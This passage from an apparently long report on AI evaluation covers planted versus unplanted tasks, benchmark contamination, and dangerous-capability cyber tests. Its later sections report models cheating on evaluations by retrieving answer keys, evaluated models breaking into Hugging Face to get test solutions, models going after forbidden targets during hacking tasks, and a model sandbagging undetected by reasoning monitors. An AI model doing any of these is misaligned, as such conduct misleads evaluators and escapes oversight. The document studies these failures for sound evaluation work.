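The text the tester sees also matters, because many models write private reasoning before the answer that the user reads. In experiments that slipped hints into questions, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 87.5% of the private texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the visible answers. A model that had found an answer key could likewise leave that out of its visible solution. These percentages are rough because they come from keyword searches, but better methods also give inconsistent results. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7% of responses as faithful and another rated 82.6%.

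### Whether an unplanned route is a failure

If a model solves problems with a planted depth of five by writing valid two-step proofs, it reasons well, but its score isn't evidence that it can carry out five-step deductions. The test failed to measure that ability because a valid proof is guaranteed to include the intended reasoning only when those steps are mandatory.

Marking a model's solution wrong because it differs from the planted one would penalise the model for finding a better proof than the author did. It would also make the score depend on what the author had in mind, which a solver can't know. The strict measure in PrOntoQA has this problem, as does the arithmetic checker that rejects a sound substitution.

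An example from Ren and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate a hack from a valid solution. A problem gives the 32-digit product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. It is probably a planted task, in which the author started from the primes and multiplied them. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because a local search replaced the intended number theory and the model checked only that its candidate matched the product. However, a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The solution is therefore a proof and deserves credit as one, although it isn't evidence that the model knows the number theory the problem's author wanted to test.

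The same distinction applies to the numbers 17 and 23. The solver who listed every pair solved the problem, and the one who guessed from the last digit did not, although neither used algebra. A tester who wants to test for algebra should change the problem rather than reject the list. With 20-digit numbers, nobody could list every pair, but the formula would still work.

Asking for a formula instead of a number may also help, because formulas are harder to guess and check. Ren and colleagues' panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark with formula answers, and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The two sets also differ in subject, so the answer format may explain only part of the gap.

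## Whether fresh problems prevent contamination

A model can also write a sound solution because it has seen the problem before. New problems stop it from repeating memorised answers, but it may still have been trained on problems from the same generator, or it may gain access to the answers during the test.

### A quadrillion problems from one template

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers 44 generated tasks, from arithmetic to Sudoku, and reports more than 10^15 possible problems for each. Even if a training set contained 10^12 of a task's problems, the chance that it included a given test problem would be only about one in a thousand. The paper therefore calls contamination "provably negligible", though in the details it limits this claim to memorised instances. It counts learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, which the benchmark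 is meant to measure.

The number of possible problems determines how likely a repeat is, but not how much a model has to learn to solve them all. For example, a template could generate problems like "Ada buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many pencils are left?" With 1,000 names, 1,000 kinds of object and 1,000 values for each of the three numbers, it produces 10^15 problems. Multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third solves all of them. A model that has learned this rule gets full marks on problems it has never seen.

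Now suppose Ada buys 6 red pencils and 12 blue ones and gives away 5. She has 13 left, but the rule gives 67. The original template never produces this problem, so a test made from it can't distinguish a model that understands the story from one that applies the rule.

Some settings can also have very few possible problems even when the total is large. The satisfiability problems in BeyondBench have 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses. With three variables and five different clauses that each contain all three variables, there are only 56 possible formulas, ignoring order. Each clause excludes a different one of the eight assignments, so three always remain and every formula is satisfiable.

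### Copies of a test in the training data

Memorised problems can greatly inflate scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference to scores, but at around 100 copies they jumped to their maximum.

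Rewording the problems or changing the numbers cut scores to between 0% and 0.04%, no better than those of models that had seen no copies. Making the models choose their words more randomly also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models, by a factor of up to 40, and long solutions were harder to recite than short ones.

New numbers therefore protect well against pure recitation. But the largest of these models had 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without the copies. A much larger model might learn both the answers and a method from the same pages, and new numbers would then remove only part of the benefit. Even the small models showed a hint of this. After further training on MATH's separate training problems, contaminated models usually got better at predicting the solutions to altered problems, although they forgot some of what they had memorised.

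Looking for signs of contamination in a finished model is less reliable than changing the problems. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model whose average score on six benchmarks rose from 20.5% to 28.8% after deliberate contamination. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the average to 31.7% and made the contamination harder to detect.

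### GSM-Symbolic and what newer models do on it

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school maths questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The solution steps stay the same, so every version is a planted task. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and also hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

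*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models. It used a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not independent. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new versions also contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. After accounting for this difference, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. The original evidence for contamination was therefore weaker than it seemed, though with only 100 original questions, a real drop of two or three points would be hard to detect.

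Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *GSM-SEM*, the latest about a year old. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored below its GSM8K score. For the last column, a language model also rewrote the stories, for example by turning a plague into a rumour, but kept the calculation the same.

| Model | New names and numbers | Story rewritten as well |
|---|---|---|
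| Grok 3 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | 2.2 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 5.2 | 11.8 |
| Average of all 14 settings | 2.4 | 8.3 |

If these models relied mostly on memorised GSM8K answers, their scores would fall by far more than two points when the numbers changed. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the 5.2-point drop, because the same model lost only 2.2 points when it reasoned less. But small drops don't rule out contamination. The GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024, and a model trained on them would do well on new versions too.

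The larger drops in the last column have several possible causes. Singh and colleagues favoured rewritten problems on which three other models disagreed, which tends to select harder ones. Some rewrites also changed the problem's meaning. In one version, a shopper takes $1,100 to a store and spends all but $11 on 1,088 pretzels and a few crackers. In another, she "spent $1100" and has 1% of her money left. Read literally, this wording means she can buy 1,099 of the main item, so that answer is arguably correct.

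In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 questions into 4,473 tests for four older models. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and odd formatting well. All four did badly when a question rested on an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem. This could happen because a model applies a familiar template, or because it has learned always to give an answer.

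### Generators that train the models they test

*Measuring AI Reasoning* compares a model that has seen three grade-school maths questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to reason to answer the next question, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. Generated tests make this kind of practice easy, because the program that generates the test can also generate any amount of training material.

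Reasoning Gym is an open example. Stojanovski and colleagues trained small models on some of its generators by reinforcement learning, then tested them on other generators and on outside benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-3B. ARC consists of visual pattern puzzles written as text.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other algebra tasks | A held-out algebra task | 5.0 | 16.7 |
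| Other games | A held-out game | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Algebra | ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 |

Some of the gains clearly extend beyond the training tasks, so practice on generated problems can teach something general. Others are too small to show this. Each held-out task had 50 problems, so 3.3% is fewer than two problems, and the half-point gain on GSM8K is smaller than its standard error. A small Llama model gained only 1.1 points on MATH from the same type of training. Part of the large gains could also come from learning to format answers as required, which the training rewarded. A geometry score as low as 0.8% could partly reflect wrongly formatted answers.

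*Reasoning Core* (2026) offers 50 more generators for training and evaluation, and about ten billion tokens of generated material. Training on this material improved a three-billion-parameter model on every reported measure of reasoning. But the ranking of this and similar collections changed with the model, the measure and the length of training. Training on short standard answers also worked better than training on correct step-by-step solutions, so a model can benefit from a generator without training on worked solutions to its problems.

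Few developers say which problem generators they use in training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, lists Reasoning Gym among the training material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the training data in broad categories, such as public web data and data generated internally. A tester who gives both models new Reasoning Gym problems knows that Nemotron 3 Super was trained on problems from the same source, but not whether Claude Opus 4.6 was.

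### When practice is contamination

Srivastava and colleagues' argument is good when the task is itself the skill being measured. A model that correctly sorts any new list can sort, however many lists it saw in training. The argument is weaker when a generator's problems are used to measure a broader skill. The BERT models trained on SimpleLogic puzzles scored near-perfectly on puzzles they had never seen, but not on puzzles from another generator.

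Whether practice counts as contamination therefore depends on what the score is used to claim. Suppose a model scores 60% on both a deduction generator and a range of other deduction tests. After practice on the generator, it scores 90% on new problems from it and 63% on the other tests. The model has become 30 points better at that generator's problems, but treating this as its improvement in deduction overstates the gain tenfold. If its score on the other tests had risen to 88%, the practice would have taught mostly deduction, and the generator's score would still be a fair guide to the model's deductive ability.

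This comparison requires held-out families, meaning types of problem the model didn't practise on. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine-learning research tasks for AI agents, separates training from test tasks and asks developers not to optimise for its benchmark. In its experiment, instructions tuned on a wider range of generated tasks worked better both on similar tasks and in held-out domains.

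Held-out task families can still closely resemble the training tasks. A held-out algebra generator in Reasoning Gym may share an answer format and wording style with the generators used in training, so a gain on it is weaker evidence of a general skill than a gain on a benchmark from another source.

### Answer keys

Every planted task has an answer before the test begins. New problems come with new answers, so regeneration doesn't prevent a model from finding them. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* distinguishes this from contaminated training data and points out that it can happen even with a benchmark published after the model. (NIST is the US standards agency, and CAISI is its centre for AI testing.)

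Some tasks can be graded without a stored answer key. An author who multiplies two primes and asks for the factors can delete the primes, because multiplying the factors in the model's answer is enough to check it. Satisfying assignments and integrals can also be checked without a stored answer. Grading a yes-or-no question requires either a stored label or a solver that can work out the answer again. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the flag usually has to exist somewhere, because finding it proves success. If the problem generator is public, the random seed is also a kind of answer key, because anyone who has it can reproduce the problem and its solution.

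Models have obtained answers during real evaluations. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that models passed some of NIST's coding and security tasks through unintended solutions, in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. Anthropic found leaked or retrieved answers in 11 of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating obtained test solutions from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

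Hamin and Edelman call a solution cheating if it undermines the measurement, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. This definition is sensible for a tester, since the score is equally misleading either way. NIST adds that loopholes allowing such solutions make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that keep to the intent of the task.

Leaks can have a small effect on an average score. When Anthropic removed the leaks and ran the 11 BrowseComp questions again, Claude still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A model that retrieved an answer may therefore have been able to find it properly. But on a benchmark with 40 tasks, one retrieved answer can add 2.5 points.

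### What each defence covers

| Defence | Memorised test problems | Practice on the generator | Answers found during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems from a public generator | Protects if there are enough different problems | No protection | No protection |
| Private generator | Protects if the problems are new | Protects unless the model trained on a close relative | No protection if the key is within reach |
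| Held-out families | Protects if the problems are new | Protects if the family really was absent from training | No protection |
| Invented worlds | Removes the benefit of remembered facts | No protection | Makes facts impossible to look up, but not the key |
| Recent material | Protects until a later model trains on it | No protection | Little protection if the source is online |

A private generator is the most direct defence against practice, but its problems may be more like public ones than its owner thinks. A model trained on thousands of public grid puzzles has also practised for a private grid-puzzle test. Keeping problems secret also doesn't rule out solutions the designers didn't intend. One of the benchmarks on which NIST found such solutions included unpublished tasks.

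In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) have a language model plan the solution steps from a textbook chapter before it writes the question. Experts found errors in 3% of a random sample of the machine-learning questions and in none of the sampled finance questions. The researchers suggest regenerating the benchmark to reduce contamination. Memorised answers to the old questions would not help on a new set, but the new questions would come from the same books and procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage on problems that suit its way of explaining things.

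SynthWorlds changes the names in its documents to create invented worlds, which stops a model from answering from general knowledge. But a model trained on thousands of similar worlds could learn the typical structure of the questions, and changing the names again would not help.

Recent material should be safe from memorisation because it didn't exist when the model was trained. Testers also use it to detect contamination, by checking whether scores drop on material published after the training data ends. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check depends on how the questions are made. A language model wrote 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. On average, the eight models tested scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training data ended than on questions from earlier papers.

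Fill-in-the-blank questions from paper abstracts gave a different result. On one such set, Llama-3.1-405B fell from 48.1% on older papers to 42.9% on newer ones. On a second set, three other models lost only 0.7 to 2.3 points. Earlier work had found a drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but the drop disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems.

Rewriting problems seems to make memorised text less useful, which is good for a test. It also means that the source material may have been in the training data even if the model's score doesn't drop. A tester who needs to exclude both memory and practice should use new problems from a family that the developer has confirmed was absent from training, and keep the answers and seeds on a system the model can't reach.

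## Planted and unplanted tasks in dangerous-capability evaluation

Developers and governments also use planted tasks to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, especially in hacking. Misjudging these capabilities can lead them to hold back a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

Hacking tests fall into three types, depending on what their authors know about the solution. In a planted-path test, the authors build in a weakness and know a route to the goal. A known-flaw test uses a real weakness that security researchers have found and published. An open-path test is an unplanted task whose authors don't know a route to the goal.

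### Planted paths, known flaws and open paths

Capture-the-flag challenges are the most common planted-path tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a set of them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced a year later, succeeded on them 73% of the time.

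These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to bring under full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

*ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of the flaw, the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it. The model earns credit for up to 16 stages on the way to taking control of the program. The larger *ExploitGym* also uses real flaws but gives no credit for partial progress.

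Exploiting a published flaw is dangerous in its own right. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that many devices remain unpatched after a fix comes out, and that the patch shows attackers where the flaw is. But testing a model on known flaws doesn't show whether it can find unreported ones.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, designed an open-path benchmark. *FrontierCyber* describes its challenges, which use real phones, databases and other software. Each challenge fixes the system, the goal and the starting position, and the model has to find its own route. Irregular plants a hidden value, called a flag, to prove success, but doesn't plant a path to it. AISI's Zero Energy applies the same idea to a whole company network.

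Some tests fall between the grades. FrontierCyber includes some older software versions with known flaws, which Irregular marks separately. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 capture-the-flag challenges based on real flaws, all but one of them unpublished. The testers know the unpublished flaws, but a model can't have learned of them from public sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of the 22 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

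### Two models on the same tests

Several organisations gave both models the same tests. The table combines results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and AISI.

| Test | What the authors know | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's atomic tasks: network attacks | Planted path | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | Planted path | 85% | 100% |
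| Atomic tasks: evasion | Planted path | 51% | 52% |
| ExploitBench | Published flaw | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Published flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | Recently published flaw | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber | Mostly no known path | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy | No planted path | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on the atomic network tasks, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to full marks there. The small gap is due more to the tasks being too easy than to their being planted, since The Last Ones is also planted and clearly separated the leading models in April 2026. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios by Irregular, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

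Errors also accumulate over the stages of an attack, as they do over the hops of a question. If an attack has 32 stages and a single failure ends it, a model that completes each stage 94% of the time finishes about 14% of attacks, while one that completes each stage 99% of the time finishes about 72%. Real agents can retry a failed stage, so the true effect is smaller.

The evasion tasks are an exception because both models score the same despite being far from the ceiling. Either GPT-6 Astra has not improved at evasion or these tasks don't capture its improvement, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

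Open-path tests avoid the ceiling but lose the known difficulty of a planted task. Irregular predicts the difficulty of each FrontierCyber challenge from features such as how closely experts have already examined the code and how many steps an attack would probably need. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled Easy, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top band, Elite. The labels therefore did not predict which of the first three bands GPT-5.6 Sol would fail more often, and they put Medium and Hard in the wrong order for GPT-6 Astra.

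Irregular expects errors in individual predictions and recommends judging a model by the whole set. It also warns that scores from different dates aren't comparable, because a challenge gets easier once someone publishes the flaw. The comparison between 34 and 86 avoids this problem because both models' scores come from the same version of the benchmark.

### ExploitBench and its newer version

In May 2026, Mythos Preview had the highest score on the ExploitBench leaderboard, with 9.90 of 16 stages. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

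OpenAI suspected that the model had benefited from reading about old flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, and used it to take control of the program. The benchmark gives full credit for this, but ExploitGym would not, because a second model there checks that the attack used the intended flaw.

The better rule depends on what the tester wants to know. An attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the result is evidence that the model could attack that old version of V8. It is weak evidence that the model could attack an up-to-date browser, whose makers have fixed the flaws the model remembers. It also doesn't show that the model can turn an unfamiliar flaw into an attack, which is the skill the task was meant to test.

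OpenAI therefore built another version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ends. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is too low because the benchmark stopped it after 300 turns. With fewer limits, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces GPT-6 Astra's lead from a factor of seven to a little over three.

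Not all of the fall from 100% to 39.0% can be attributed to memorisation, because a model that had memorised nothing from the original version could still score much lower on the newer one. The original gives partial credit and combines five attempts at each flaw, while the newer version reports how often the model takes full control, including of official Chrome releases. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow full control, so a score of 100% may be impossible on the newer version.

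Keeping test material private doesn't necessarily prevent high scores either. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how compiled programs function without the source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can't have read published solutions to these tasks, but its score leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure a better model.

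While working on the newer ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These discoveries are stronger evidence than any ExploitBench score that it can find new flaws.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. Building it took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in.

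GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

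GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs. A model with a 75% success rate on this network would do that only about 3% of the time. The runs show that Astra can break into Zero Energy reliably, but because they all used the same network, they give much less information about how many other networks it could break into.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that stop the public version of the model from helping with attacks. This is the right choice for measuring ability, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do.
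- No security team was watching the network. A slow or noisy attack that defenders would have noticed could succeed here.
- A setup error gave the models internal access that AISI had not intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a head start.

The setup error matters most for the claim that the network was hardened, because part of the route may have depended on that error, which the reviewed design wouldn't have included. Real companies make such mistakes too, so the result is still relevant to them. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also still valid if all three models had the same access.

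### Whether planted bugs resemble real ones

A high score on planted flaws would be better evidence about real attacks if planted flaws were like the ones programmers leave by accident. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, using flaws that a program had inserted into existing software. They used more than 80 years of processor time to run eight fuzzers on 20 target programs. Fuzzers look for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs.

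The fuzzers found many of the inserted flaws but none of the 50 known real flaws in the same collection, probably because the inserted flaws lay much closer to the parts of the program that the fuzzers reached easily. Newer insertion methods made the flaws harder to find, though still easier than real ones. A tester who looked only at inserted flaws would have greatly overestimated how well the fuzzers find real ones.

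Fuzzers don't read code the way a language model does, and a human expert can hide a flaw more carefully than the insertion programs did. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is closer to current practice. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and teams searched for flaws with systems that combined language models and conventional tools. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

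The real discoveries show that the systems' ability to find planted flaws carried over to real ones to some extent, but it's unclear how well, because nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained. If there were 20, the systems found a larger share of the real flaws than of the planted ones, and if there were 500, they found a far smaller share.

Irregular's results also point to a gap for language models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every atomic task in finding and exploiting flaws, but on only 38% of FrontierCyber. Some of the gap may come from longer attacks or stronger defences, and some FrontierCyber goals may be impossible, so the gap doesn't measure only the difference between planted and real flaws.

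Published flaws are also a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody managed to find. Undiscovered flaws are probably harder to find on average. A benchmark of known flaws can therefore make finding new ones look easier than it is, even if all of its flaws are real.

### What success and failure establish

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into well-defended networks, and initially thinks the chances are even. In the first test, the designers have planted a fairly easy path. A capable model would pass 95% of the time, but so would half of the models that lack the ability. In the second test, nobody knows a path. A capable model would pass 40% of the time, since there may be no way in, and a model without the ability would pass 1% of the time. The tester can use these invented figures to work out how much each result should change the initial estimate.

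| Result | Chance if the model is capable | Chance if it isn't | Probability that it is capable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes planted-path test | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Fails planted-path test | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Passes open-path test | 40% | 1% | 98% |
| Fails open-path test | 60% | 99% | 38% |

Failing the planted test is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a solution certainly exists, but passing is only weak evidence that the model has it. In the open test, success is nearly conclusive evidence of the ability, while failure is only weak evidence of its absence, because the network may have been impossible to break into.

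How much we can learn from a model's failure on the planted test depends on two assumptions. The first is that the planted path is no harder than the routes into real networks. If the test's designers hide the only weakness extremely well, a capable attacker could fail the test and still break into companies with more obvious weaknesses. The theory of planted problems gives no reason to think this is rare, since a generator can produce problems that are far harder to solve than to make.

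A model can also fail to complete a planted path for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary office computers. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer would therefore have been wrong to treat the first result as proof of safety.

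The other assumption is that the model performed as well as it could in the test. In AISI's ranges, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench doubled when it ran into fewer limits. Failure within a fixed budget therefore doesn't show that the model would fail with a larger one, and a determined attacker may be willing to spend more.

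A failure on an open-path test can become more informative after another model succeeds. Before anyone had broken into Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have meant that the network was secure. GPT-6 Astra's success ruled out that explanation, provided that both models started from the same position. Sol's failures are now good evidence that it is worse than Astra at this kind of attack, at least within the budget it had.

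FrontierCyber's Elite challenges have not reached that stage. No model has solved any of them, so the results can't distinguish goals that are impossible under the rules from ones that are only very difficult. If a later model solves three of the seven, the earlier failures on those three will become informative, but failures on the other four will remain ambiguous.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

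OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold called Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists two ways a model can reach it. The first is being able to find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks from them without human help. The second is being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

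Planted-path and known-flaw tests can't show that a model meets the first condition, because somebody already knows the flaws, but they can help show that it doesn't. A model that fails simple capture-the-flag challenges at full effort is unlikely to break into many well-protected systems. The tests stop being useful for this once models pass them. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag test and another older benchmark, CVE-Bench, because its models now do too well on them.

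OpenAI's statements follow this pattern. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said the model had. The evidence between the two statements included open-path tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas or directions.

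GPT-6 Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the released version's protections, and the model adapted its attack to the released version in another 12 hours. It also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and built a working attack within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were less alarming. GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in widely used software but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. In the browser challenge the model solved, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections. The two assessments could differ because OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. They could also differ because of the choice of targets or what each organisation counts as hardened.

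Success in one assessment outweighs failure in the other, because failure on an open path is ambiguous. OpenAI's tests are therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can break into some well-protected systems. They are weaker evidence that it can break into "many", as the first condition also requires, because a browser and an operating system are only two targets. It is still reasonable to treat the model as Critical, since waiting for a larger sample could mean releasing it without the stronger protections that the threshold requires.

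Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second condition. According to Constantin, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra meet the threshold. The models found their own route from a general goal, but the missing defenders and the setup error leave some doubt about whether the network counts as a hardened target.

It will be harder to show that a future model falls below such a threshold, because the planted tests that once gave clear failures are now too easy and failures on unplanted tasks are ambiguous. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

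### Models that recognise a test

A planted network can look artificial. It may be small, have no ordinary users, and contain one convenient weakness next to a file called "flag". A model that recognises the network as a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

If a capable model in the planted-test example deliberately failed half of the tests it could pass, it would fail 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that lacks the ability. The probability that a model is capable after it fails would then be 51% instead of 9%, so the tester would learn almost nothing from a failure.

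OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform without being detected by the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the model to do this, so the finding doesn't show that it underperforms on its own initiative. But it does mean that testers can't rely on reading the model's reasoning to check that it is making a full effort.

Success is much less vulnerable to this problem, because a model can't break into Zero Energy without the ability to do so. As long as the flag isn't available by other means, recovering it shows that ability whether or not the model knew it was being tested.

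Recognising a test can also make the task easier. A player in a capture-the-flag contest has reason to keep looking because they know that a flaw exists and that a person can find it, while somebody examining an ordinary company's software has no such assurance. OpenAI found an example in a biology test that asked which of five designed proteins would attach to a target. OpenAI had deliberately withheld the fact that exactly one was correct, but some early versions of the model worked it out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

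Open-path tests are less likely to contain such clues, but if the assigned goal is impossible, a persistent model may look for another way to obtain the flag. This happened when models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks with a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the forbidden target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A tester who can't guarantee a solution therefore has a stronger reason to isolate the test and check how the model obtained the flag.

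### Planted errors in biology

Biology tests often plant an error instead of a solution path. In ProtocolQA, the model is given a published laboratory procedure with a serious mistake added, along with a description of the failed result, and must say how to fix the procedure. TroubleshootingBench has three questions about subtler mistakes in each of 52 unpublished procedures, which came from scientists who had carried them out.

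OpenAI compares the scores with an expert level, the 80th percentile of a group of PhD experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, where the expert level is 36.4%, and 41.4% on ProtocolQA, where it is 54%. The model sometimes refuses to answer for safety reasons. Counting every refusal as correct raises its scores to 63.5% and 45.4%, still above the expert level on TroubleshootingBench and below it on ProtocolQA.

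These scores don't show that a person using the model would succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. A test question gives the model an accurate description of a failure that somebody has already noticed, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice the failure, describe it well enough for the model to help, and then carry out the advice by hand.

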